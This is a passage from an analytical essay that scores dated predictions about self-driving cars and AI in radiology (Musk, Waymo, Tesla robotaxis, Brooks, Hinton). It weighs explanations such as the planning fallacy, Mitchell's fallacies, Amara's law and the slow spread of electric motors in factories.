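|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | A car capable of full autonomy | October 2018 | Customers' cars still need supervision | Not met | At least 3.7 |
| October 2016 | Demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Tesla never staged it | Not met | At least 8.4 |
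| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | End of 2020 | None in 2020 | Not met | At least 4.5 |
| July 2020 | Basic functionality for Level 5 | End of 2020 | Driver assistance | Not met | At least 13 |
| January 2025 | Paid unsupervised service in Austin | June 2025 | Employees in the cars at first; some rides without them from January 2026 | Met late | 2.4 |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for about half the US population | End of 2025 | Limited service in Austin, and drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area | Not met | At least 3.1 |
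| April 2025 | Millions of fully autonomous Teslas | End of 2026 | 1,958 on the Texas register | Not yet due | None yet |
| January 2026 | Service in a quarter to half of the US | End of 2026 | Eight cities in two states | Not yet due | None yet |
| December 2026 | Unsupervised driving works everywhere on Earth | End of 2027 | Pending | Not yet due | None yet |

The ratio for July 2020 is as high as 13 because Musk gave himself less than six months, and each extra year of waiting therefore adds about two to it. It does not mean that this was his worst forecast. His best ratio, so far only about 1.3, comes from his longest-range forecast. In October 2014 he suggested that people would be able to sleep in a self-driving Tesla by 2023. Between 2018 and 2023, he never put the goal more than 22 months away.

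The figure of 31 covers public statements from September 2013 to September 2025 that a Tesla would drive itself, or that customers would be able to use one that did, by a date that has now passed. A statement about two different events counts twice, and a promise that Musk later renewed counts again. One of the 31 predictions came true in full by its date. In June 2025 Musk said that a new Tesla would drive itself from the factory to its buyer's home on the 28th of that month, and one made the trip of about 15 miles with nobody inside.

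Two more predictions had come true in a weaker form. Autopilot arrived on highways in 2015, after Musk predicted that it would handle 90% of a driver's miles, and the Austin launch went ahead with employees on board. The other 28 had not come true. A generous judge might also count the August 2022 prediction that self-driving would be in wide release in the United States by the end of the year. Tesla did give the software to all its North American buyers that November, but it was driver assistance.

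The rule leaves out five predictions: a launch date that Musk called tentative, two about when factories would start making a new model, one about other carmakers' opinions and one about approvals abroad. 刘 (2026) recalls the prediction about approvals in *特斯拉股东大会划重点*. In January 2026 Musk expected Europe and China to approve Tesla's supervised software in February, and in December he was still hoping for China's approval that month. Including all five would make 36 predictions and four successes, so the rule has little effect on the result. However, most of the 36 are versions of the same promise with a new date.

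Three of Musk's predictions have a deadline of 31 December 2026, and it looks as if all three will fail. Tesla is in eight cities, where he predicted "dozens", and has a couple of thousand driverless cars, where he predicted millions. He also said "confidently" that owners would be able to add their cars to the robotaxi fleet during 2026, but Tesla has since postponed that to 2027.

Musk made his newest prediction on 3 December, at Tesla's annual meeting, where he said he was 99% confident that Tesla's unsupervised self-driving system would work "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). The prediction includes an event, a date and a probability, which is more than Hinton gave, and its Brier score will be 0.98 if it fails. However, people could still dispute whether the event has happened. *Tesla sollen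 laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (trend.at, 2026) reports that Musk added that availability would depend on regulators. The prediction is therefore about capability, which will be hard to demonstrate in countries that do not allow the software to run without a driver.

### Robotaxis in December 2026

Waymo has by far the largest robotaxi service in the United States. *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas on 1 September, the day Waymo opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counted 14 cities a day later. Sundar Pichai, who runs Waymo's parent company Alphabet, put the number at 15 in October.

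Waymo's service is concentrated in a few cities. The company does not publish the size of its fleet in each city, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates. San Francisco had more than 1,200 cars, Los Angeles more than 900 and Phoenix more than 500. Dallas had about 100, Houston and Orlando had just over 50 each, and San Antonio and Denver had a few dozen each. The three largest fleets made up about 70% of the total.

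California's regulator publishes better figures on Waymo's rides than Waymo does. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was a record and 50% more than a year earlier. But third-quarter rides were 3% below the second quarter's because July and August were weak. September's weekly rate was only about 8% above the previous weekly peak, in April. Waymo was still growing in its main market, but no longer very fast.

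Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the quarter, and 47.9% of those miles had no rider, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. For each ride, a car drove about 8.2 miles, 4.25 of them with a passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that a break from freeway driving may have left them badly placed. Human ride-hailing drivers also spend a lot of time driving without passengers, so the problem is not unique to driverless cars. Because of the empty miles, Waymo's total mileage is almost twice the distance it carried passengers. Even with those miles included, the total is about 0.04% of the roughly 80 billion miles Californians drive each quarter.

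Tesla's service is newer and changing quickly. In late October, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) described a small fleet in six metropolitan areas that kept to slow roads and largely avoided highways. Tesla added Fort Worth and San Antonio in November, bringing the total to eight cities in Texas and Florida. It also runs cars in the San Francisco Bay Area, but with a driver in each one. Lambert says Tesla keeps drivers in the cars because it does not want to give California's regulator the data it would have to share without them.

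Judgements from early in the year are therefore out of date. In January Brooks called Tesla's operation a "facade" that was not on the way to becoming a real service. By 10 November Tesla had slightly more vehicles than Waymo on the Texas register, 1,302 against 1,297. But registration only permits a company to use a car, and many of the registered cars may rarely carry passengers.

The gap between the two companies is much bigger in mileage. 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026) cites a Tesla safety report that says Tesla had driven 10 million driverless miles by December. That is less than a third of what Waymo drove in California alone in three months. Tesla's total in October was a little over 3 million miles, so either the service grew very fast in a few weeks or Tesla changed what it counts.

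The size of the service areas is a poor measure of either company's progress. Waymo's areas total more than 1,700 square miles, based on the Bloomberg figures and the nearly 250 square miles it added in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Tesla's eight areas total about 1,600 square miles, including 690 in Austin and about 25 each in Orlando and Tampa. The totals are similar, but a company can easily draw a wide boundary, and a passenger in Austin cares more about how long the car takes to arrive.

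Among smaller American services, Amazon's Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026.

The other large services are in China. Baidu said that its Apollo Go gave 250,000 driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025, about as many as Waymo had reported that spring. Its rivals Pony.ai and WeRide each had roughly 1,000 robotaxis by the start of 2026, and WeRide also runs driverless taxis in Abu Dhabi. Baidu also missed its own target. In December 2015 it aimed to have self-driving vehicles in commercial use within three years, but it didn't begin charging for rides with no driver or other employee on board until August 2022. Baidu's delay ratio is therefore 2.2, which is between Brin's and Musk's.

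### Whether these services are what the companies promised

Brooks argues that the meaning of "self-driving" has drifted. The term originally described a car with no driver on board and no remote driver sending it commands, and people imagined a family owning one. It now describes a taxi service that needs a good deal of human help. In his yearly scoring of technology predictions, he uses the label "hemming and hawing" for cases in which something appears to work without people while the company keeps quiet about the people involved.

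Brooks's best evidence is a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to a remote worker to confirm this. They passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. The requests came in faster than the staff could answer, and waiting cars blocked intersections until Waymo paused the service. Brooks also describes people who use an app to earn about $20 per task for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger has left open. A taxi driver would do this, so some of the driver's work has moved to other people.

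The California figures show how often the cars need remote assistance in normal times. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops in the third quarter in which Waymo's remote team helped a car. That is about 4 for every 100 rides, or 4.9 for every 1,000 miles, the same rate per mile as in the previous quarter. At that rate, a typical American, who drives 13,500 miles a year, would need help more than once a week. The figure counts stops, so it may miss questions that staff answered while a car was moving.

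Even so, this is too little help for people to be secretly driving the cars. The total is about 73 stops an hour across the state. If each took five minutes of someone's time, an average of six people would have been busy at any moment, for a fleet of more than 2,100 cars. Waymo needs more staff than that on duty because requests bunch together, as the power cut showed, but far fewer than one per car.

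What the helpers do also matters. SAE International's standard separates remote assistance, in which a person gives a car information or advice, from remote driving, in which a person steers or brakes it from elsewhere. Only remote driving makes the human the driver. The original meaning that Brooks gives excludes a remote driver "offering control inputs", and a worker who confirms that a traffic light is dark isn't obviously doing that. By this test, Tesla's robotaxis may have a weaker claim to be driverless than Waymo's. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that Tesla's staff move stuck robotaxis remotely, which sounds like remote driving, though only for a few metres.

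Remote assistance is therefore a reason to doubt how cheaply and reliably a robotaxi service can run, but a weak reason to say that the cars are not driverless. The car has no driver from the perspective of a passenger sitting behind an empty seat or a regulator deciding who is in charge of the vehicle.

The limited service area is a stronger objection, but it applies to only some of the promises. Ford promised a Level 4 car, which by definition has a limited area, and GM promised to serve dense cities. Either company could reasonably have declared success if it had built what Waymo now runs in San Francisco. But Musk promised full autonomy, and a car limited to Austin achieves much less than that. The objection also applies to Urmson's prediction, because a teenager who lives outside the service area still needs a licence.

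The basic robotaxi promise, that the public could hail a car with nobody at the wheel, was met late. It came true in Phoenix in 2020, and people can now hail one in many more American cities and several Chinese ones. The promises of robotaxis on a large scale have not been met. No company has a million robotaxis, the cars provide a tiny share of journeys, and two of the companies that made such promises have closed their programmes.

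### Privately owned cars

The record is worse for cars that people can buy. Nissan, BMW and Musk all promised self-driving ones, but as of December 2026 no carmaker has delivered an ordinary customer a car that can drive itself unsupervised wherever a person could, so the verdict is "not met". The closest system from an older carmaker is Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, which went on sale in Germany in 2022 and takes over driving in slow motorway traffic.

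Tesla's customers have driver assistance, and it is popular. According to 刘, 1.7 million people pay for the software, which Tesla calls Full Self-Driving. In the United States, its name is now "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In Europe, Tesla renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving after Germany called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Tesla has made a similar change in China.

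Tesla's new target for unsupervised driving in customers' cars is the second quarter of 2027, and it covers less than the original promise. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said in October that owners would begin by adding their cars to Tesla's robotaxi fleet. As Lambert points out, such a car would drive itself only where Tesla's taxis already run, whereas Musk had been selling buyers a car that would take them to their destination while they slept. Some of those buyers may not get even this, because their cars have an earlier computer, HW3, which Tesla sold as sufficient for full self-driving. On the same earnings call, Tesla skipped a popular shareholder question about upgrading these cars, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*.

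A private buyer may get a driverless Tesla sooner through the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals. In November Tesla invited some customers to order one for $29,990 plus $299 a month for the software, and Musk says Tesla will sell a few in December. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, objected in October that owners would not be able to use the car at all. That now looks too strong, since Ehsan describes a car that works inside Tesla's service areas, though its owner cannot drive it anywhere else.

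Owners would also need Tesla's help whenever the car got stuck, because the software for moving it themselves is not ready. Musk told shareholders that giving everyone on the internet that ability would be dangerous, and he expects Tesla to keep most Cybercabs for its own fleet. If the December sales go ahead, they will be the first real instance of a weaker form of the promise, a privately owned car that can operate without a driver in parts of a few cities.

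The target for ordinary Teslas would still be unmet. If Tesla meets it on the last day of June 2027, it will have taken 11.7 years from October 2015, 3.9 times as long as Musk predicted, and the cars will be able to drive themselves only inside Tesla's taxi zones.

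## The case that forecasters were systematically overconfident

One explanation for the missed predictions is that forecasters consistently underestimated how long AI would take and were much too sure of their estimates. This explanation doesn't imply that anyone lied. In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that every field has self-serving reasons to promote itself, but they think that many deep-learning researchers sincerely believe their own predictions.

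### The pattern of misses

The record looks one-sided. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) listed 23 predictions about driverless cars that he had collected from industry leaders in 2017. Seventeen had fallen due by the end of 2021, and he judged that none had come true. In his 2026 scorecard, he counted 20 predictions, of which 18 had fallen due, and still found no successes. Musk's record is only slightly better, with one full success in 31 predictions.

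The direction of these misses is weak evidence of overconfidence, because a prediction that something will happen by 2021 is also correct if it happens in 2018, and so can fail only by being late. How often the forecasters missed is stronger evidence. If the executives had chosen dates they had an even chance of meeting, and their predictions were independent, the chance of missing all 17 would be about 1 in 131,000. But if copying reduced the 17 predictions to three separate judgements, the chance would be one in eight.

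The best-known forecasters claimed much better than even odds, which makes their record look worse. Hinton called his prediction "completely obvious". Musk said in April 2019 that he felt "very confident" about robotaxis the following year, in a passage the psychologist Gary Marcus quotes in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*. If three independent predictions each deserved 90% confidence, all three would fail only once in a thousand times. So even a few independent misses are good evidence of overconfidence, if the speakers were as sure as they sounded. Listeners also act on that confidence, and the resident who wrote in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's.

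The strongest sign of bias is that some forecasters did not lengthen their estimates after a miss. For years, Musk kept predicting that self-driving was less than two years away. Brooks, citing Peter Norton's book *Autonorama*, writes that General Motors promised at the 1939 World's Fair that autonomous vehicles would arrive by 1960, and promised them again at the 1964 fair. Hinton is a partial exception because he later lengthened his estimate.

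### The planning fallacy

Psychologists have a well-tested explanation for this mistake, which Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*. People underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they have often seen earlier projects run late.

Kahneman and Tversky traced the mistake to the information that planners use. Most planners look mainly at the details of the project rather than at how long similar projects took. They imagine the steps to completion and estimate the time for each. But a plan can go wrong in many ways, and even if each is unlikely, the chance that at least one occurs may be high. Suppose a building will be finished on time only if ten independent things, such as deliveries and the weather, go to plan. If each has a 90% chance of going to plan, the chance that all ten do is about 35%. Planners who add extra time rarely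 add enough, because they stay too close to their first estimate.

The remedy is to take what psychologists now call the outside view, which means setting aside the details of the project and asking how long similar projects usually take.

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their undergraduate theses when they would submit them. The 33 who finished during the study had predicted an average of 33.9 days but took 55.5, about 1.6 times as long. Only 30% of the 37 students finished by the date they had predicted. The students also gave a date that assumed everything went as badly as possible, and fewer than half had finished even by then. They had no commercial reason to predict early dates, so people can underestimate completion times without one.

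A second experiment by Buehler and colleagues may explain why people don't allow more time after missing earlier dates. The researchers asked 123 students when they would finish a computer assignment that took about an hour. Some first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar work, but their predictions were still too optimistic. The bias disappeared only among students who also had to describe how this assignment might take as long as usual. Students who finished late tended to blame temporary circumstances specific to that assignment, and someone who explains each delay this way can still trust the next date after missing many.

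The planning fallacy fits Musk and the carmakers well because they were making predictions about their own projects, but it does not obviously explain the size of their errors. Brin's delay ratio was the same as the students', but the ratio for Musk's 2015 prediction is at least twice as high. The students knew that people regularly finish theses, whereas nobody had ever built a fully autonomous car.

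This explanation is harder to apply to Hinton, because he was not running a radiology project. Buehler and colleagues found that other students were too pessimistic when predicting when someone else would finish the assignment, guessing 8.5 days on average when the actual figure was 6.8. But Hinton was not a detached observer either, since he had spent decades on neural networks. Kahneman and Tversky note that intense involvement in a problem makes people neglect comparable cases.

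The outside view is also limited because it needs a group of similar projects, and Kahneman and Tversky warn that some predictions have hardly any. Their example was the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, and full autonomy may have looked just as unusual in 2015. They suggest changing the unit of comparison, for example from each project's cost to the percentage by which it went over budget. The delay ratio applies the same method to time.

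A forecaster who uses the delay ratio can still be too optimistic, because a delay that has not ended gives only a lower bound on the correction. In December 2015, Musk expected complete autonomy in about two years. By April 2019 he had waited 3.3 years, so the delay ratio was already at least 1.7. If he had multiplied his new estimate for a million robotaxis by 1.7, he would have predicted early 2022 instead of the end of 2020, and he would still have been wrong. The correction was also imperfect in the second student experiment, where the exercise removed the average bias but left the typical error at about two days because some students were now too pessimistic.

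### The first-step fallacy

Another proposed cause is that forecasters treat an early success as a known share of the total work required. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2012) credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming this the first-step fallacy. Dreyfus compares it to climbing a hill and concluding that you will reach the sky if you keep going.

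An example shows how the fallacy makes predicted timelines too short. Suppose a team spends nine years building a car that can handle 90% of the situations it meets. If the team thinks it has done 90% of the work, it will expect to finish in one more year. But Narayanan and Kapoor quote the rule of thumb that "The last 10% is 90% of the effort". If that is right, the team has done a tenth of the work and, at the same pace, has 81 years left. Real teams can speed up by spending more or finding better methods, so the rule can't predict when they will finish, but it does explain how a team can make real progress every year and still keep expecting to finish in the next one.

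Dreyfus meant the stronger claim that the path may not lead to the goal at all. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) repeats a comparison by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who likened AI researchers' claims of progress to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon.

The two cases count against this stronger claim. Waymo's test cars led to a public taxi service, and radiology software progressed from single diseases to much broader tasks. The early work was real progress toward what the forecasters predicted, but they misjudged how much more was needed.

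### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell opens her paper with missed predictions that driverless cars would arrive in 2020, including a 2016 prediction in *Business Insider* that there would be 10 million of them. She argues that four fallacies make people overconfident about AI. In the first, a form of the first-step fallacy, people see a machine do one impressive thing and assume that the field is much closer to general intelligence.

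The second fallacy is to assume that whatever is easy for people will be easy for machines. Computers beat people at chess long before robots could walk down a crowded pavement. The roboticist Hans Moravec explained that evolution has refined perception and movement over a very long time, so people don't notice how much work their brains do. An experienced driver can tell without effort that a pedestrian is about to step into the road, so an engineer may underestimate how hard this is to program.

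This fallacy explains less about radiology. One of Mitchell's examples is AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 rule that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second. An experienced radiologist can sometimes spot an abnormality on a scan that quickly, and software has become good at the same task. Ng's rule was therefore fairly accurate for image interpretation, but it doesn't cover the rest of a radiologist's job.

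Mitchell takes her third fallacy, "wishful mnemonics", from the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that programmers would name a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" and then believe that it understood something. He suggested calling it "G0034" instead and trying to convince people that it understood. Mitchell extends the point to tests. Researchers give a test a name like "reading comprehension", and when a program does well on it, journalists report that computers read better than people. Tesla encouraged a similar mistake by selling driver assistance as "Full Self-Driving". In radiology, people can quickly go from saying that a program detects one disease better than doctors to saying that it outperforms doctors in general.

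The fourth fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain and does not depend on having a body. Mitchell quotes Hinton, who noted that the largest neural networks had billions of connections while the brain has trillions, and was sure that "the hardware people will fix that". This fallacy has the least to do with the missed predictions, because a program does not need a body to interpret a scan, and much larger networks have turned out to be very capable.

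Mitchell's list is more useful for explaining how a person could go wrong than for identifying which predictions will fail. Many people who expected larger networks to keep improving were also reasoning from early successes, and they were right. Mitchell published her list after the 2020 deadlines had passed, so those misses illustrate her argument without testing it.

### How critics of AI hype use the two cases

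Narayanan and Kapoor look for the causes in the culture of deep learning. Researchers believe that the same methods will solve almost any problem given enough examples, so they have little reason to study how one problem differs from another or to ask experts what their work involves. Narayanan and Kapoor compare predictions that AI will make professions obsolete to the inventor of the typewriter announcing the end of writers. They add that machine learning's main early uses were advertising and product recommendations, where mistakes did little harm, so researchers got used to calling a problem solved once a program did well on a test.

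Narayanan and Kapoor also think that deep-learning researchers learned to ignore sceptics. A 1986 paper in *Nature*, which Hinton co-wrote, contained nearly all the core ideas of deep learning, but the field did not become widely known until the 2010s. Hinton had heard for decades that neural networks would not work, and he had recently been proved right. That experience probably explains his confidence in 2016 better than the planning fallacy does. It also made his confidence partly reasonable, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that most of the beliefs they criticise contain some truth.

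The linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, go further in their book *The AI Con*. In an extract published by Literary Hub as *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, they write that self-driving cars are "perpetually just around the corner". That fits Musk's promises but not the technology, since Waymo was already giving about 250,000 paid rides a week when the book came out in 2025. According to Publishers Weekly's review, Bender and Hanna also argue that "driverless" robotaxis usually need help from remote drivers. The California figures on remote assistance do not support this for Waymo.

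Critics of hype object to promises that go far beyond the sensible uses of machine learning, but not necessarily to AI in radiology. Truthout's *AI Hype Is the Product and Everyone's Buying It*, for example, considers it sensible to use software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need the most attention.

Marcus used the two cases most directly. He put Hinton's remark and Musk's prediction of a million robotaxis in an "AI Hype Hall of Fame", and argued that forecasts of AI matching Nobel Prize winners by 2026 or 2027 belonged there too. He called these forecasts "absurd beyond words" and doubted that AI would do Nobel-calibre work on its own within a few years. AI systems have since solved several famous open problems in mathematics. Mathematics is only part of science, but these results make Marcus's dismissal look overconfident as well.

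Famous failures are also a poor sample, because people remember bold predictions that failed better than cautious ones that came true on time. Two famous misses therefore can't show that AI forecasters in general are biased. That would take a large set of predictions collected by someone who didn't know how they would turn out. Brooks's list of industry predictions is better evidence than Marcus's pair, because he compiled it in 2017, before most of the predicted dates had passed. But it covers only one technology during a period of unusual excitement.

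### Brooks's forecasts of January 2018

On 1 January 2018, Brooks also published his own dated predictions about self-driving and electric cars, AI and robotics, and spaceflight, and promised to grade them every January until 2050. He wanted to temper what he saw as irrational expectations, such as the belief that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear. In most of his predictions about cars, he wrote that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. In a few, he wrote "not in my lifetime", by which he meant not before 2050.

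| Event | No earlier than | What had happened by December 2026 | Brooks's view | Result on a plain reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 | Correct, because the Phoenix service was not a meaningful one | Arguably wrong by less than three months |
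| Freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | 2021 | No such lane | Technically correct, but too optimistic | Correct |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo in about 15 cities | Likely to be correct | Not yet due, but likely to be correct |
| Driverless taxi service in a major US city that can pick up and drop off anywhere in its area | 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco by 2024 | Only looks as if it has happened | Wrong by about eight years |

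In January 2026 Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up "pretty well", though overall he had been "a little too optimistic". Part of this success comes from the form of the predictions. A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event comes early, so someone who had said "no earlier than 2100" about everything would still have a nearly perfect record. Brooks recognised this problem in 2022, when he asked whether he deserved any credit for his prediction about reserved lanes, which had not appeared because nobody was working on them.

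His claim to have been too optimistic is also hard to check. Only one of the 18 predictions in his table about cars has a "by" date. He predicted that a major city would ban parking and human-driven cars from a substantial area by 2031. Under his original rules, none of the other 17 predictions can count as too optimistic, however long the events take.

Brooks also decides what counts, which matters most for the last prediction in the table. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He did not count it, because people help the cars remotely and the cars are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop. His objection about the stops is fair, since he was predicting a service as convenient as an ordinary taxi, but a car that gets occasional remote advice is still driverless. Brooks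 had allowed at least 14 years for such a service, and it took about half that. His error was smaller than Musk's in 2015, but in the opposite direction.

He also underestimated how fast Waymo would expand. In January 2026 he thought it had a good chance of doubling from five American cities to ten by the end of the year. It had about 15 by October, although it would need to more than triple that number in 2027 to prove his prediction about 50 cities wrong.

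Other sceptics made bigger mistakes. Michael Hiltzik wrote in his January 2024 *Los Angeles Times* column, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, that sceptics had been "ultimately validated" when authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. But those were Cruise's cars. Waymo's kept running, and its service has since grown much larger. Hiltzik also quoted Brooks's warning that another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and enthusiasm, might be "just around the corner", but it has not arrived.

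Like the observers in Buehler and colleagues' experiment, the sceptics expected other people to take longer than those people did. This suggests that the bias towards early dates was strongest among people building or promoting the technology. Excessive certainty was more widespread, affecting both Musk, who was too sure that robotaxis would come soon, and Brooks, who was too sure that they would not.

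## The case that the predictions were right but early

A more sympathetic explanation is that the forecasters were wrong about the dates but right about where the technology was heading. On this view, a missed date shows only that the event is late. Hinton now defends his own prediction this way.

### Hinton's revised account

In an interview for a *New York Times* article of 14 May 2025, Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had not made clear that he meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He also made a new prediction, without a date, that a "combination of A.I. and a radiologist" would do most medical image interpretation and make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient" and more accurate, as quoted by AuntMinnie.

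In June 2026, in *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he was more apologetic about his 2016 forecast, calling it "a bad prediction" and agreeing that he had been "way early". But he also made a more ambitious prediction, that "in the end" AI would do nearly all the scans, with radiologists perhaps helping on "a few very tricky cases". AI would then read most scans without a radiologist, whereas his 2025 prediction kept one involved. The two predictions are consistent only if the partnership between AI and radiologists is temporary. Asked whether there would be fewer radiologists, he said he didn't know for sure.

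Hinton gave two reasons for his mistake. One was that demand for scans is elastic, so hospitals do more of them when interpretation gets faster and cheaper. The other was that he had not known enough about what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the work on a former student with a medical degree who "didn't particularly like people" and had taken a job only interpreting scans.

This second reason helps show that Hinton's restatement mostly doesn't narrow his explicit prediction that software would "do better than radiologists". Gans also understood it as a prediction about diagnosis from images. But the restatement doesn't improve Hinton's score, because the verdict of "met in a weaker form" already rests on image interpretation alone.

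The advice to stop training radiologists made sense to Hinton only because he believed that interpreting scans was the job. It was a broad claim based on a false belief, rather than a narrow claim that his audience misunderstood. Some people have since exaggerated his advice. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, writes that Hinton expected the profession to disappear within five years, which goes beyond what he said in Toronto.

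Hinton's claim to have been right about the direction also applies only to images. The number of American radiologists has gone up, and he no longer predicts whether it will rise or fall. He has played down his original remark, recalling it as "just a lecture at a hospital" that he had not considered a public statement. He did say it at a hospital, but the famous version comes from the Toronto conference.

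### Amara's law

The general form of this defence is Amara's law, the idea that people tend to overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, who led a forecasting organisation called the Institute for the Future.

Nobody seems to know when Amara first said this. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates the usual wording to 1978. The science writer Matt Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, quotes Paul Saffo, who worked for Amara from 1984 and suspects that the original is in a report from the 1960s or 1970s. Saffo says Amara did not name the law and thought of it as an observation. The idea was familiar by 1965, when the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider quoted a similar saying about what people can do in one year and in five or ten, and called it "a modern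 maxim". So the law is a rule of thumb that experienced forecasters found useful, and nobody derived it from a record of predictions and outcomes.

Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) plausibly argues that technologists focus on the technology and overlook the economic system it has to fit into. A new product has to get through purchasing departments, compatibility checks, staff training and the habits of its users, and the result is "not failure, just a delay due to friction". Its example is VideaHealth, whose software finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists welcomed the help, but a coloured overlay persuaded them to adopt the product because they could show it to patients who were reluctant to have a filling. The company learned this only by working with dentists. Over a longer period, thousands of firms make adjustments like this and build on one another's work, so the eventual effects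 can be larger than anyone expected.

Friction of this kind can explain why a working product was deployed late, but not why a product did not yet work. Musk's October 2015 prediction was about capability, and Tesla had plenty of customers willing to pay for full autonomy. Tesla missed the date because it did not have the product. Similarly, even with faster purchasing, hospitals in 2021 could not have bought software that outperformed radiologists across the usual range of images, because none existed.

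Amara's law also suffers from a selection problem, because people usually illustrate it with technologies that succeeded. One of Ridley's examples unintentionally shows this. In 1791 the physician and poet Erasmus Darwin wrote that steam would soon pull barges, drive "the rapid car" and carry a "flying-chariot" through the air. By 1814, when George Stephenson was building his first locomotive, most people had given up on steam transport. Darwin turned out to be right about the barge and, more or less, the car, once steamboats and railways spread, but steam never became a practical way to fly. In 1814 all three predictions would have looked early, and no one could have used Amara's law to identify the one that was wrong.

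Ridley makes the law more precise than most people do. He suggests that expectations are too high for about ten years, roughly right at 15 and too low by 20. He applied this to self-driving cars in a column written after the program AlphaGo began beating champions at the board game Go in 2016. He could "almost guarantee" a wave of disappointed reports in ten years' time, and he thought the cars would be "popping up everywhere" ten years after that.

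On that schedule, the disappointment was due in 2026 at the earliest. It came in about 2022 and 2023, when Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo and GM suspended Cruise's service. By 2026 robotaxi services were growing again. Ridley seems to have been right about the order of events but to have expected the first stage too late. The second stage is not due until at least 2036.

### Electric motors in factories

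The electric motor is the best-documented example of a long delay followed by a large effect. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces how American factories adopted it. Factories probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the power capacity for driving machines. Their share rose to 25% in 1909, overtook that of steam by 1920, and reached about 78% by 1929.

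Most of the benefit depended on redesigning the factory. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long metal shafts along the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole building. Workers had to place the machines in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

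At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Replacing the engine saved little money, because the fuel used to generate electricity was typically between 0.5% and 3% of the cost of production. During the 1890s, some factories began to give each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Later they put a motor on each machine and removed the shafts.

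Only then could owners arrange the machines in the order of the work, use overhead cranes anywhere in the building and put up lighter roofs. Manufacturers who did this often reported 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. Yet some older plants kept their shafts until the 1960s.

The effect on the economy came later still. Devine's figures imply that output per hour in American manufacturing grew by about 1.3% a year between 1889 and 1919, and by about 5.6% a year in the following decade. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, the economic historians David and Wright (1999) attribute the acceleration to the new kind of factory built around electric power, and use this history to think about the future of computers.

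Suppose someone had predicted in 1883 that electricity would become the main source of power for factory machinery within five years. It took about 37 years, a delay ratio of more than 7. Even Musk's 2015 prediction does not look unusually late by comparison. Electric power was still hard to find in the statistics 16 years after its first use but was dominant 30 years after that, so low adoption ten years after Hinton's remark is weak evidence that software will never take over image interpretation.

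But the example only partly supports the forecasters. A manufacturer who had believed the five-year prediction and waited for electricity would have lost decades of production. Nobody in 1883 could have known that electric motors would succeed rather than fail as steam-powered flying machines had. Some of the delay also came from waiting for better motors and cheaper electricity, so the history doesn't separate friction from unfinished technology as neatly as defenders of AI predictions might like. Before 1885, most motors produced less than one horsepower, and in the early 1890s a large plant could still run its machines more cheaply on steam.

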